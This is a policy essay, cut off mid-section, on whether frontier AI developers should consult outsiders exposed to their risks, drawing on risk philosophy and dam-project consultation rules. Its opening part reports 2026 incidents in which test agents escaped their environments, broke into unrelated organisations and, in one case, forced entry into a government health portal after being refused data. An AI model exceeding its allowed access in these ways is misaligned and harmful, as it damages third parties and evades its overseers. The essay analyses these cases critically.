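# Consulting people exposed to frontier AI risks they did not choose

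## People exposed to frontier AI risk who never agreed to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, and their decisions about training, testing and release can endanger people who have no dealings with the companies. A model might break into a stranger's computers or help someone make a biological weapon; in the worst case, people might lose the ability to correct or stop it. Consultation means asking people for their views before making a decision and taking the answers into account, without handing them the decision. Many governments require it before someone builds a dam, a mine or a power station. The questions of whether AI developers owe outsiders something similar, and how anyone could organise it worldwide, are newer and less settled.

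Real cases emerged in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond the bounds of internal work at OpenAI and Anthropic and got into the computers of organisations that had no part in that work.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share open-source models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous agent system entered part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement but did not know whose model was used in the attack. It was still investigating whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

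On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's security staff had noticed odd activity, but the company was slow to work out where it led. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. It reports that the company learned it was the source when it asked for credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been. A week after the announcement, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners. OpenAI's later technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), showed that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their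 test environments.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July, sent notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The headline of Chan's (2026) press report, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, describes two of three companies as failing to notice, but Anthropic had reached only those two.

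These organisations were affected by chance. One had a web domain that matched the name of a made-up company in the test, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. Another was a security firm whose scanner automatically ran a malicious software package that the model had published; the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A model found the third while scanning some 9,000 targets. Someone could have caught the name clash by looking up the domain, but nobody could have identified the other two organisations in advance to warn them.

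In the Australian case, OpenAI's warning came almost three months after the breach. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines asked for unpublished data, was refused, and then forced its way into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, dates this to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

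The email came 83 days after the break-in, and OpenAI had known about the breach for the last four weeks of that time. The company attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice in remarks reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

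Those exposed in this case were the agency, the researchers and academics who use the portal and, less directly, the patients whose data underlie its statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles also said that the agents' contacts with three other government sites looked entirely normal. But the premier of New South Wales has since said that an agent got into a research database at one of those sites, his state's crime statistics office, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). An OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had reported another improper access to that state's government within 48 hours.

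The known damage in all these cases is modest: some data, some credentials and a good deal of staff time. The cases matter for consultation because OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to run agents without the full safeguards of their public products, and outsiders found out through the consequences. In the hacking tests there was a reason for this, since a developer has to let a model try to hack in order to measure what it can do. Anthropic believed that its test environment had no internet access, so it could hardly have warned anyone of a break-in it did not expect. But it did know that it was testing hacking skills of uncertain strength, and it says that it tests a model for safety before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of". A company can tell outsiders about that uncertainty in advance.

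### From training to release

A developer first chooses how large a model to build and what data to train it on. During pretraining, the first long phase, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and other material, over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, some of which involve tools such as a web browser. Testing takes place during and after training. Some tests measure ordinary skills, while others measure dangerous abilities such as hacking. For the dangerous abilities, the developer often switches off safeguards that the public product will have. Outside evaluators run some of the tests or supply the environments for them, as the firm Irregular did for Anthropic.

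Before any release, a company's staff may already be using the model for their own programming and research. This internal deployment can last for months or, if the company never sells the model, for as long as the model is useful. A company that wants to release the model decides which safeguards to add, usually publishes its test results in a document called a system card, and often gives selected customers access first. After release, it can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Outsiders could still change different things at each stage, but their exposure can start well before release. OpenAI describes the stronger of the models that attacked Hugging Face as a research prototype that it never meant for the public, so a consultation at the point of release would not have covered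 it.

### Who is exposed, and who can opt out

Definitions of frontier AI differ in emphasis. In security advice to its agencies, the Australian Government uses the term for the most advanced models available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) emphasises breadth, describing general-purpose systems that can do many kinds of task. Both capability and breadth matter for consultation, because high capability makes the possible harm serious, and breadth makes it hard for a developer to list its model's uses and the people they might hurt.

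A third party is a person or organisation that faces a system's risks without building it, buying it or choosing to use it. The same person or organisation can be a third party to one system and a customer of another. Hugging Face, itself an AI company, was a third party to the models that had broken in. When it began to analyse the attack, it was a customer of the commercial frontier models it tried first, whose safety filters blocked the work.

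An involuntary risk is a chance of harm that someone did not accept and cannot reasonably avoid. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made a similar distinction in the journal *Science* in 1969. He wrote that people weigh the risk of a voluntary activity by their own values and adjust, while a controlling body sets the terms of an involuntary one. The risks of using a chatbot are mostly voluntary, since someone who dislikes its mistakes can close the account and avoid its bad advice. But closing the account does not reduce the chance that an agent built on the same model breaks into the computer systems of the hospital that holds the person's records. That risk is involuntary for the user, just as it is for a neighbour who has never used the product.

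The organisations in the 2026 incidents could partly have avoided the harm. Anthropic says its models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, and the Australian portal was an old system, so better defences would have lowered the odds. But the owners would still have had no choice about whether an agent tried to get in, and a small firm cannot defend itself as well as a large platform can.

Of the people exposed to frontier AI risk, those who maintain and operate computer systems are the easiest to find. Nobody knows which of them an AI agent will harm, but software registries, hosting platforms, hospitals and government agencies are likely candidates. Many have associations or security teams that a developer could contact now. The people whose data they hold are also exposed, but they are far more numerous and will seldom know which systems they depend on.

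Biological misuse puts whole populations at risk, because a model could give a malicious person the expert guidance needed to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The infection would spread to people whether or not they use AI, and it would do the most damage where health care is weakest. Nobody can identify the victims beforehand. Unlike in the hacking cases, the evidence comes from capability tests and expert judgement rather than from an outbreak traced to a model.

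AI can harm workers without any accident or malice. An employer may buy a system that works as promised and then need fewer translators, who had no part in the purchase. Some workers also use AI themselves, but often because a manager told them to, which leaves them little freedom to stop. Workers are better placed than the future victims of a pathogen, because many already know they are exposed and some have a union to speak for them.

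Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct them or shut them down, would endanger everyone. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at Daily Maverick, takes up the technology critic Tristan Harris's complaint that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion: "Did they ask us?" Harris also says that the heads of the leading laboratories believe there is a 20% chance of human extinction. He doesn't name them, and the figure should be treated with caution, but the complaint doesn't depend on it. Sidley wants a public vote, though he admits he has no idea what question to put on the ballot.

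The 2026 incidents were not loss of control in this sense. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, OpenAI described its models as fixed on a narrow test objective, and Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion themselves. But the agents did things to outsiders that their developers did not intend and, in some cases, did not notice for months.

### Informing, consulting, sharing a decision, obtaining consent

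Calls for the public to have a say in AI can mean very different things. The standard account of the differences is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme, and she drew her examples from urban renewal and anti-poverty schemes in which officials invited poor residents to take part but kept the decisions for themselves.

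Her ladder has eight rungs, each giving citizens more power over the result than the one below. At the bottom are manipulation and therapy, where officials use meetings to win residents over or to treat their discontent as the problem. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these three tokenism because citizens hear and are heard, and may get a few seats on a committee, but officials don't have to act on what they say. Real power begins with partnership, in which citizens and officials negotiate and share the decision. Above it are delegated power, where citizens hold the majority or a veto, and citizen control. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc.

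A developer planning to test a model's hacking ability could involve outsiders in four ways. It informs them if it tells software registries and governments that the test will take place and whom to call if something looks wrong. It consults them if it asks beforehand what containment and notice they would want, and weighs their answers. It shares the decision if their representatives have votes on the body that sets the test's conditions. It obtains their consent if the test cannot go ahead until they agree. The ladder has no separate rung for consent, and the closest equivalent is the citizen veto under delegated power.

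Consultation in the full sense requires more than the rung of that name on Arnstein's ladder, because it includes a duty to take the answers into account. Her suspicion still applies, since a company can hold hearings, publish a summary and do what it had always meant to do, and from outside this may look just like real consultation. She also assumes residents whom officials can find and who can meet in a hall, so the ladder's top rung is hard to picture for a risk that everyone on earth shares. Risk managers have a less political tradition to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards make communication and consultation run alongside every stage of the work, but they leave this activity out of their own survey of unsolved problems in frontier AI to keep the scope manageable.

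Australia's response to the Medicare breach is about informing affected parties, not consulting them. On 10 November the government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government is requiring companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) more carefully reports that the review asks officials to consider such a duty but does not create one. OpenAI has said that it would support mandatory disclosure. With such a rule, Services Australia could have learned of the breach several weeks sooner, which would have been worthwhile. But it would still have learned only after the break-in, and it would have had no say in how OpenAI ran the agent.

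## Whether imposing a risk requires asking those who bear it

Chauncey Starr's 1969 article distinguished voluntary from involuntary risks and concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If that were right, a company that exposes strangers to danger would have to meet a far stricter standard than one that endangers only willing customers. The estimate is weak, but the idea that involuntary risks call for a stricter standard has held up better, though philosophers still disagree about what it obliges anyone to do.

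### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Starr used accident records to infer what risks people would accept, without asking them. He assumed that a society that has lived with an activity for years has struck a balance between its dangers and its benefits. For several activities, he plotted the estimated risk of death against the estimated yearly benefit per person in dollars. Voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, fell along one curve, and involuntary ones along another. The curves were about three orders of magnitude apart, which is the factor of 1,000.

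Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce Starr's result from his own data and could not. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted new curves, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for the involuntary activities and with less than the second power for the voluntary ones. The fitted curves cross, so the ratio between them depends on where one measures it. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative, though they agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure matter a good deal. They also noted that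 Starr had hedged his figures and that people who cited him often left the hedges out.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, one of which was voluntariness. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) recounts that two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. The first was dread, which covered how catastrophic, how surely fatal and how frightening a danger was. The second was unfamiliarity, which covered how new, delayed, poorly understood and involuntary it was. In later studies dread also included lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits. On this evidence, much of what Starr had attributed to voluntariness came from other features that accompany it. For example, the neighbours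 of a nuclear plant did not choose it, but they may also fear a catastrophe and resent that other people get most of the electricity.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed. Nuclear power ranked second, behind handguns and ahead of smoking and motor vehicles, which kill far more people. But dread had become more important, and involuntariness and lack of control contributed more to it. The sample was small and frontier AI was not on the list. Still, a danger that is new, poorly understood, possibly catastrophic and outside people's control would score badly on almost every scale.

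These findings explain why people object to a risk, but they cannot show that anyone is obliged to heed the objection, since people also dread things that are quite safe. Showing that requires an argument about what people owe each other.

### A veto for everyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing it down without checking who is below. The careless thrower intends no harm, but most people would say he has done wrong even if the brick lands on empty pavement. Smith asks which right he could have infringed. A bystander may use force to stop someone from creating such a risk, and a court may punish them afterwards, even though nobody was hurt. The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be hurt. If so, only the person at risk can waive that right,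 much as only the patient can agree to an operation, so everyone exposed has a veto.

If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, people could block each other's ordinary activities, since these often impose small risks on others. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that anyone in town could then forbid anyone else to drive there. A stranger could also forbid someone to heat a house with coal, because doing so slightly raises the stranger's chance of illness.

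Unanimity quickly becomes unlikely as a group grows, even if each person is almost certain to agree. If each of *n* people agrees independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them agree is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.999, the chance is 37% for 1,000 people and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 people. For 8 billion people to have a 50% chance of all agreeing, each person's chance of refusing could be at most about one in 11.5 billion.

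People's answers are not independent, because neighbours talk and read the same news, which makes unanimous consent more likely. If 1,000 people each had a 99.9% chance of consenting and always answered alike, the chance of unanimous consent would also be 99.9%. But a single committed opponent reduces that chance to zero, and people who know they hold a veto may refuse in order to be paid. Young children cannot consent at all. Free, prior and informed consent, the standard for certain projects affecting Indigenous peoples, does not require every individual to agree, because a community gives it collectively.

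Defenders of the right have tried to narrow it. They could apply it only to risks above some probability, which would exempt careful driving. Robert Nozick, who posed the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw why this is awkward for a believer in natural rights. In that tradition, stealing a pin violates a right, however little the owner misses it. Since the theory sets no minimum harm, it is hard to see how it could set a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm needn't be treated like a small certain harm, but argues that a theory of rights offers no basis for deriving a threshold. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* lists others who reached similar conclusions, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) describes the difficulty as apparently fatal to the right unless someone can justify a threshold.

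Lercher, in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a narrower right, which covers only negligent, reckless or intentional risks and which other considerations can override. A careful driver would not violate it, nor would a developer who ran a well-contained test without asking anybody. The right is less helpful for judging a company that believes its product carries some chance of catastrophe and goes ahead, because recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and people disagree about what would justify this one.

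In her essay *Imposing Risks*, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that it was permissible to turn on the stove but that she ought not to have caused the death. On this view, the neighbour's complaint depends on what actually happened, which nobody can know in advance. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the legal philosopher Oberdiek replies that a risk should be judged by the evidence a reasonable person would have gathered before acting. His standard bears on Anthropic's hacking tests, where the made-up company turned out to have a real company's web domain. Thomson's standard places the wrong in the break-in, but under Oberdiek's the failure to look up the domain was already a fault. His standard also gives a developer some duty to ask outsiders when asking could reveal a danger.

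### Paying people instead of asking them

Nozick thought of rights as a boundary around each person and considered three ways to treat an action that might cross it: prohibit it, permit it if the risk-taker compensates the people actually harmed, or permit it only if the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not. He argued that compensation after the event is not enough for every kind of harm. If anyone could assault a stranger as long as they paid compensation, people would live in fear, and those who were never attacked would get nothing for it. He also thought that compensating people only for their losses gives the risk-taker all the profit from a deal in which the other side could have bargained for a share.

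Compensation would let society go on driving, and it might work tolerably well for a break-in at a software company, but it works badly for deaths. The dead cannot receive it, and often nobody could trace a death to its cause. Hansson explains that studies of disease reliably detect an added risk only if it raises the normal rate by about 10% or more. About 60 million people die each year, so 8,000 more deaths scattered over the world would not show up in the total.

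Paying everyone in advance avoids the problem of tracing. If, for example, people would accept $10 for a one in a million chance of death, a developer that exposed 8 billion people to that chance would owe $80 billion. But a poor person might accept ten cents, and the developer could then save money by exposing the poor. If the developer set the price itself, people would be paid without having agreed to anything.

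Nozick's principle also requires people who forbid someone a risky but ordinary activity, such as driving with epilepsy, to compensate that person for the disadvantage. A developer would have little claim to such compensation, because training a frontier model is not an ordinary activity.

### Hansson's fair system

Hansson starts from the same right as the strict view but asks when other considerations override it. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of rules. If a risk were acceptable whenever its total benefits exceeded its total harms, one person could have to carry a deadly risk for other people's profit. If the benefit had to go to the exposed person, a stranger's car would be unacceptable, because it does nothing for the people it endangers. A rule of reciprocity solves this problem by letting me drive near you because you may drive near me. Hansson extends the exchange to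 different kinds of risk, so that someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another.

A society could meet all these conditions and still send a lower class into dangerous work for lives barely better than they would have without a society. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement. His final rule allows a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves the exposed person better off. He calls this a preliminary proposal and admits it needs more detail.

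Hansson's rule requires a company to show that it is acceptable for each particular person to bear the risk, whereas an ordinary risk-benefit analysis requires it to show that the risk is worth taking. His example is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, compared with ten from venting. Hansson holds that a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so much risk.

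*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns the idea into a procedure. The analyst identifies who is exposed, who benefits and who decides, then looks for combinations of these roles that raise an ethical problem. The executives of a frontier AI company decide and benefit, and they are also exposed, since a pandemic or a loss of control would endanger them too. A farmer without an internet connection is exposed and may eventually benefit, for instance from a new medicine, but decides nothing. The rule requires evidence about what the farmer gains and whether the share is fair, though not the farmer's consent. A company in San Francisco is unlikely to judge this correctly without asking farmers or people who know their lives.

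### Comparing complaints one by one

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also protects individuals without giving them a veto. An action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on comparing each person's complaint against the action with each person's complaint against the alternative, without adding complaints together. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. He should be rescued no matter how many viewers the interruption would annoy.

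The strength of a complaint about a risk depends on when it is measured. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), defends the ex ante view, which measures it before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the right action under this view as the one that satisfies the strongest individual claim, where the strength of a claim depends on the policy's expected value to that person. The view's appeal is clear in the case of a vaccine that saves every child from a common and serious disease but kills one in a million. Beforehand, the vaccine is in each child's interest, so no parent has a reasonable complaint. An ex post view measures the complaint by the outcome. Some child will die of the vaccine, and that child's complaint is as serious as any could be.

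Measuring complaints ex post threatens to rule out aviation and bridge-building, since both will kill someone, and Scanlon himself worried that his theory might be "too confining". Measuring them ex ante can permit a policy that is certain to kill thousands, if the risk to each person is small enough. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante approach has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of by what anyone knows, a change that has large effects for AI.

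The ex ante view also makes it unclear why people who lose out from a policy should be compensated if the policy was a good bet for everyone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* counts this against the view.

A developer can make the comparisons contractualism requires without talking to anyone, if it knows how much each person stands to lose and gain. Often it will not know, so contractualism gives it a reason to consult people, but as a way to collect facts rather than as something owed to them for its own sake.

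### Hypothetical consent and elected governments

When real agreement is impossible, it might be enough that people would have agreed. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi added the assumption that they knew they had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the highest average welfare. Hansson's main complaint is that the two started from nearly the same thought experiment but recommended different attitudes to risk. Someone who says that the public "would have agreed" has usually settled the answer by assuming how cautious the public is. A simpler objection is that people who would have agreed still haven't been asked, and there is little reason to guess their answer when they can be.

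A defender of the AI companies can say that the public has already consented, because voters choose governments, governments decide what is legal, and training a frontier model is legal. This argument has some merit. Driving is legitimate even though no driver has every pedestrian's permission, in large part because elected legislatures set speed limits, require insurance and can change the rules. In evidence published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee on toxic substances described government as a proxy for people who cannot choose what is in their air. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much AI risk is too much.

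A legislature or regulator can act as a proxy for the people exposed to a risk only if it considers that risk. If none has considered whether a company may run hacking agents without safeguards, the absence of a ban is not a decision to allow it. Voters also choose between whole programmes covering tax, health and much else, so a vote for a party doesn't show what the voter thinks of AI. This weakens the claim that elections supply consent, but it does little to weaken the claim that an elected government may decide on its citizens' behalf, once it has considered the matter and if it can reverse its decision.

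The argument fails more completely for foreigners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the United States has about 4% of the world's population. The Australians who used the Medicare portal had elected no one with authority over how OpenAI ran its agents. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Delhi, in remarks quoted by Daily Maverick, that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries" or by a few billionaires. A foreign government can negotiate for its people, and a treaty would be a form of authorisation, but an American election cannot substitute for one.

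Future people can't vote or be consulted, so the objection that elections exclude them applies equally to consultation. In both cases, the most one can demand is that someone living speaks for them.

### A dam and a model

Suppose a dam has a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing and killing all 10,000 people downstream, and an AI model gives each of 8 billion people a one in a million chance of death. The model's risks could be independent from person to person, or they could all come from a one in a million chance of a single catastrophe that kills everyone.

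| | Dam | Model, independent risks | Model, shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10,000 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 99.99% | practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that everyone exposed dies | 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 1 in a million |

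The individual chances for the dam and the model differ by a factor of 100, but few people can grasp that difference intuitively. *Risk Within Reason* gives a similar pair, one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, as an example of risks that people have great difficulty telling apart.

When the model's risks are independent, its expected deaths are 8,000 times the dam's. But it could also benefit 800,000 times as many people, so if the benefit per person were equal, its ratio of benefit to expected deaths would be 100 times higher. Both are impermissible on the strict view because neither has everyone's agreement. Under Nozick's third option, at $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, the dam's builders owe each neighbour $1,000, or $10 million in all, and the developer owes $80 billion.

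Under ex ante contractualism, the dam is harder to justify. A person downstream has a complaint 100 times stronger than anyone has against the model, and the 8 billion weak complaints do not add up to a strong one. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) examines the same conflict in public health, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and concludes that the ex ante view captures many of our intuitions there, but perhaps not all. Under ex post contractualism, the model is harder to justify. The dam will almost certainly kill nobody, while the model will kill about 8,000 people, each with a full complaint. Only a comparable loss to someone else could answer that complaint, for example the death of a patient who needed a medicine that the model would have found.

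Whether a risk is acceptable under Hansson's rule depends on who gets the benefits. The dam fails the rule if the electricity goes to a distant city and the valley gets only the danger. It may pass if the villagers receive cheap power and a fair share of the income, even if the risk to each of them is 100 times the individual risk from the AI model. The model fails the rule for anyone who gains almost nothing from it, however small the risk.

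Harsanyi's choosers would compare averages and agree with the expected-value calculation. Rawls's choosers would look at the people who die, who are equally badly off in both cases. They would accept either project only if someone would be as badly off without it.

Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If the chances in the example are yearly, the dam's risk equals the upper limit and the model's equals the lower. But the regulator wrote these limits with people living near a power plant in mind, and they restrict each person's risk without restricting how many people are exposed.

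Each person's chance of death and the expected number of deaths are the same in both forms of the model, so anyone who counts only these must be indifferent between them. Ex ante contractualism is also indifferent, at least if a complaint can concern only one's own death. Most people would think the shared catastrophe is worse. It would also kill everyone they love and prevent all later generations from existing, and a theory can agree with them only by counting those losses. An ex post view does worse if it weighs a complaint by the chance that anyone will ever have it. Such a view would prefer the risk of extinction, because the independent risks are certain to leave victims and the shared risk almost certainly leaves none.

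The objective version of the ex ante view gives a different result again. A dice throw has an objective chance, but whether a trained model will escape control in the circumstances it is going to meet may already be settled. "One in a million" then describes the developer's ignorance. If the model is going to escape, everyone's objective risk may be close to certainty, and everyone's complaint may be almost as strong as a complaint against certain harm, even though nobody knows enough to make it.

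If a shared risk ends in extinction, compensation is impossible because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A national government can accept a flood risk for a valley in its own territory, but no electorate has given it authority over the survival of other nations. Hansson also rejects the usual defence of expected values here. Minimising expected deaths works for road safety because luck evens out over many accidents, but it cannot even out over a single event. He gives nuclear war and major ecological threats as examples. On his account, it is rational to refuse a small chance of ending everything while accepting many separate risks with the same expected death toll.

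The argument so far assumes that the one-in-a-million estimate is correct. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which extra safeguards apply. Hansson makes the related point that, for a layperson, the chance that experts are mistaken may be the larger part of the danger. Suppose that a developer estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is one in 1,000. Each person's risk is then about 11 in a million, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. This is above the level that the British regulator regards as broadly acceptable, and it gives people outside the company a reason to want to see how the estimate was made.

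## How consultation works for dams, mines and power stations

The builder of a large dam usually has to publish an assessment of the dam's risks and ask the people nearby for their views before it can get a permit or a loan. Some of these duties come from national law and treaties, and others from the banks that lend the money.

The best-known lenders' rules are those of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in companies in developing countries. Companies that take its money must meet eight Performance Standards, the current version of which dates from 2012. The World Bank lends to governments and has its own consultation standard, Environmental and Social Standard 10 (ESS10). Many commercial banks have signed the Equator Principles (2020), a benchmark for managing the environmental and social risks of projects that relies heavily on IFC's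 standards.

Suppose a company asks IFC to help finance a hydropower dam. The reservoir will flood two farming villages, fishing communities live downstream, and the power line will cross the hunting grounds of an Indigenous people. The consultation steps would be much the same for a mine, a power station or a data centre.

### Working out who is affected

IFC first screens the project and assigns it a category, which determines what IFC has to publish about the project (IFC, 2012). Category A is for projects whose possible harms are significant and "diverse, irreversible, or unprecedented", and the dam belongs in it. Category B is for limited harms that are mostly confined to the site and largely reversible, and Category C is for minimal ones.

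Projects outside the top category can still cause serious conflict. *Incorporation of a new Broad Community Support requirement* (2026), a submission to IFC by the campaign group Inclusive Development International, cites research by Ganson, Jamison and Henisz which found that most conflict around IFC projects follows Category B investments. That may partly reflect how many projects are in Category B, but a B rating is still a poor reason to consult less.

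The company then has to find out who lives in what IFC calls the project's area of influence. This includes the dam, the access roads and the power line, places where the project will have predictable effects later or farther away, and places affected by the combination of this dam and others on the same river. The company must look for people whom the project would hurt more than their neighbours because they are, for example, poor, disabled or landless, and plan separate measures for them. If it relies on village heads or other representatives, it has to make every reasonable effort to check that they speak for the village. The result is a list of affected communities and a plan for engaging with them.

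Consultations on dams often leave out people who live downstream. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that reported in 2000, found that dam builders had commonly overlooked them, although a dam can ruin fishing and flood-fed farming far downstream.

### Asking before the choices are made

Before the first meetings, the company has to tell people what it wants to build, how large it will be, how long the work will last, what the dangers are and what it proposes to do about them. It must also explain how the consultation will run and how to complain. The information has to be in the local language and in a form people can understand, which for a dam probably means a short summary and a map as well as the full assessment. The meetings should produce a written record of objections, local knowledge and requests.

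The usual failure is to consult people after the important decisions, when they have little left to influence. Devex's *Consultation, participation and disclosure of information* describes a power project in Albania that the World Bank supported. The Bank's Inspection Panel, which handles complaints about its projects, found no record of any attempt to seek out the people concerned. Officials held consultations only after the key decisions, without giving proper notice or releasing the project documents beforehand. The Panel concluded that real engagement could have brought out people's fears and prevented harm.

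Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose parties are mostly European and Central Asian states, covers decisions on listed activities, including large dams, opencast mines and power stations. It requires governments to let the public take part early, "when all options are open", to take due account of the outcome, and to publish the decision with reasons. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment also requires consultation while all options are open, and it gives the public at least 30 days to comment on the developer's environmental report. Thirty days is short for a technical document of several hundred pages, and the period starts only once the report exists, when the developer has often settled on a site and a design. A government that waits until then to consult the public may meet the minimum period and still breach the requirement to consult early.

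One drawback of consulting early is that there is less to show people. The World Bank's *Tip Sheet on Stakeholder Engagement* (2023) acknowledges that the parts of a project are often vague at the first stage, but advises staff to start gathering information about the people concerned anyway. IFC likewise wants consultation to begin while the company is still identifying the risks, and to continue as new ones arise. But IFC often joins a project after the company has chosen the site and started work, when it is too late to move the dam. It then reviews the consultation that has already taken place.

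English law has no general duty to consult, but a public body that does consult must do so fairly. Courts usually judge fairness by four tests called the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case in which parents challenged the London borough of Brent's plans to close and merge schools. The body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage. It must give people enough reasons to consider the proposals intelligently and enough time to respond. It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. These tests would apply to a planning authority that consulted on the dam, but not to the company.

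In *Moseley* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that a public body must sometimes tell the people it consults about options it has already rejected. The government had cut the money that helped poorer households with council tax, a local property tax. Haringey, another London borough, consulted residents on a scheme that passed the cut on to most of those households. Its documents gave the impression that there was no alternative, although the council could have raised the tax, cut services or used its reserves. The court found the consultation unfair because residents needed to know about these alternatives, and why the council had rejected them, to respond sensibly. The ruling does not require every public body to list every rejected option. The omission mattered here because the people most affected were poor and could hardly have worked out the council's finances for themselves. The court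 declared the consultation unlawful but did not order a new one, since the scheme had been running for some time.

If a company planning an 80-metre dam asks villagers only how it should compensate them, they cannot usefully object that a 60-metre dam would spare one of the villages unless somebody tells them that engineers considered that option.

### Negotiating the terms

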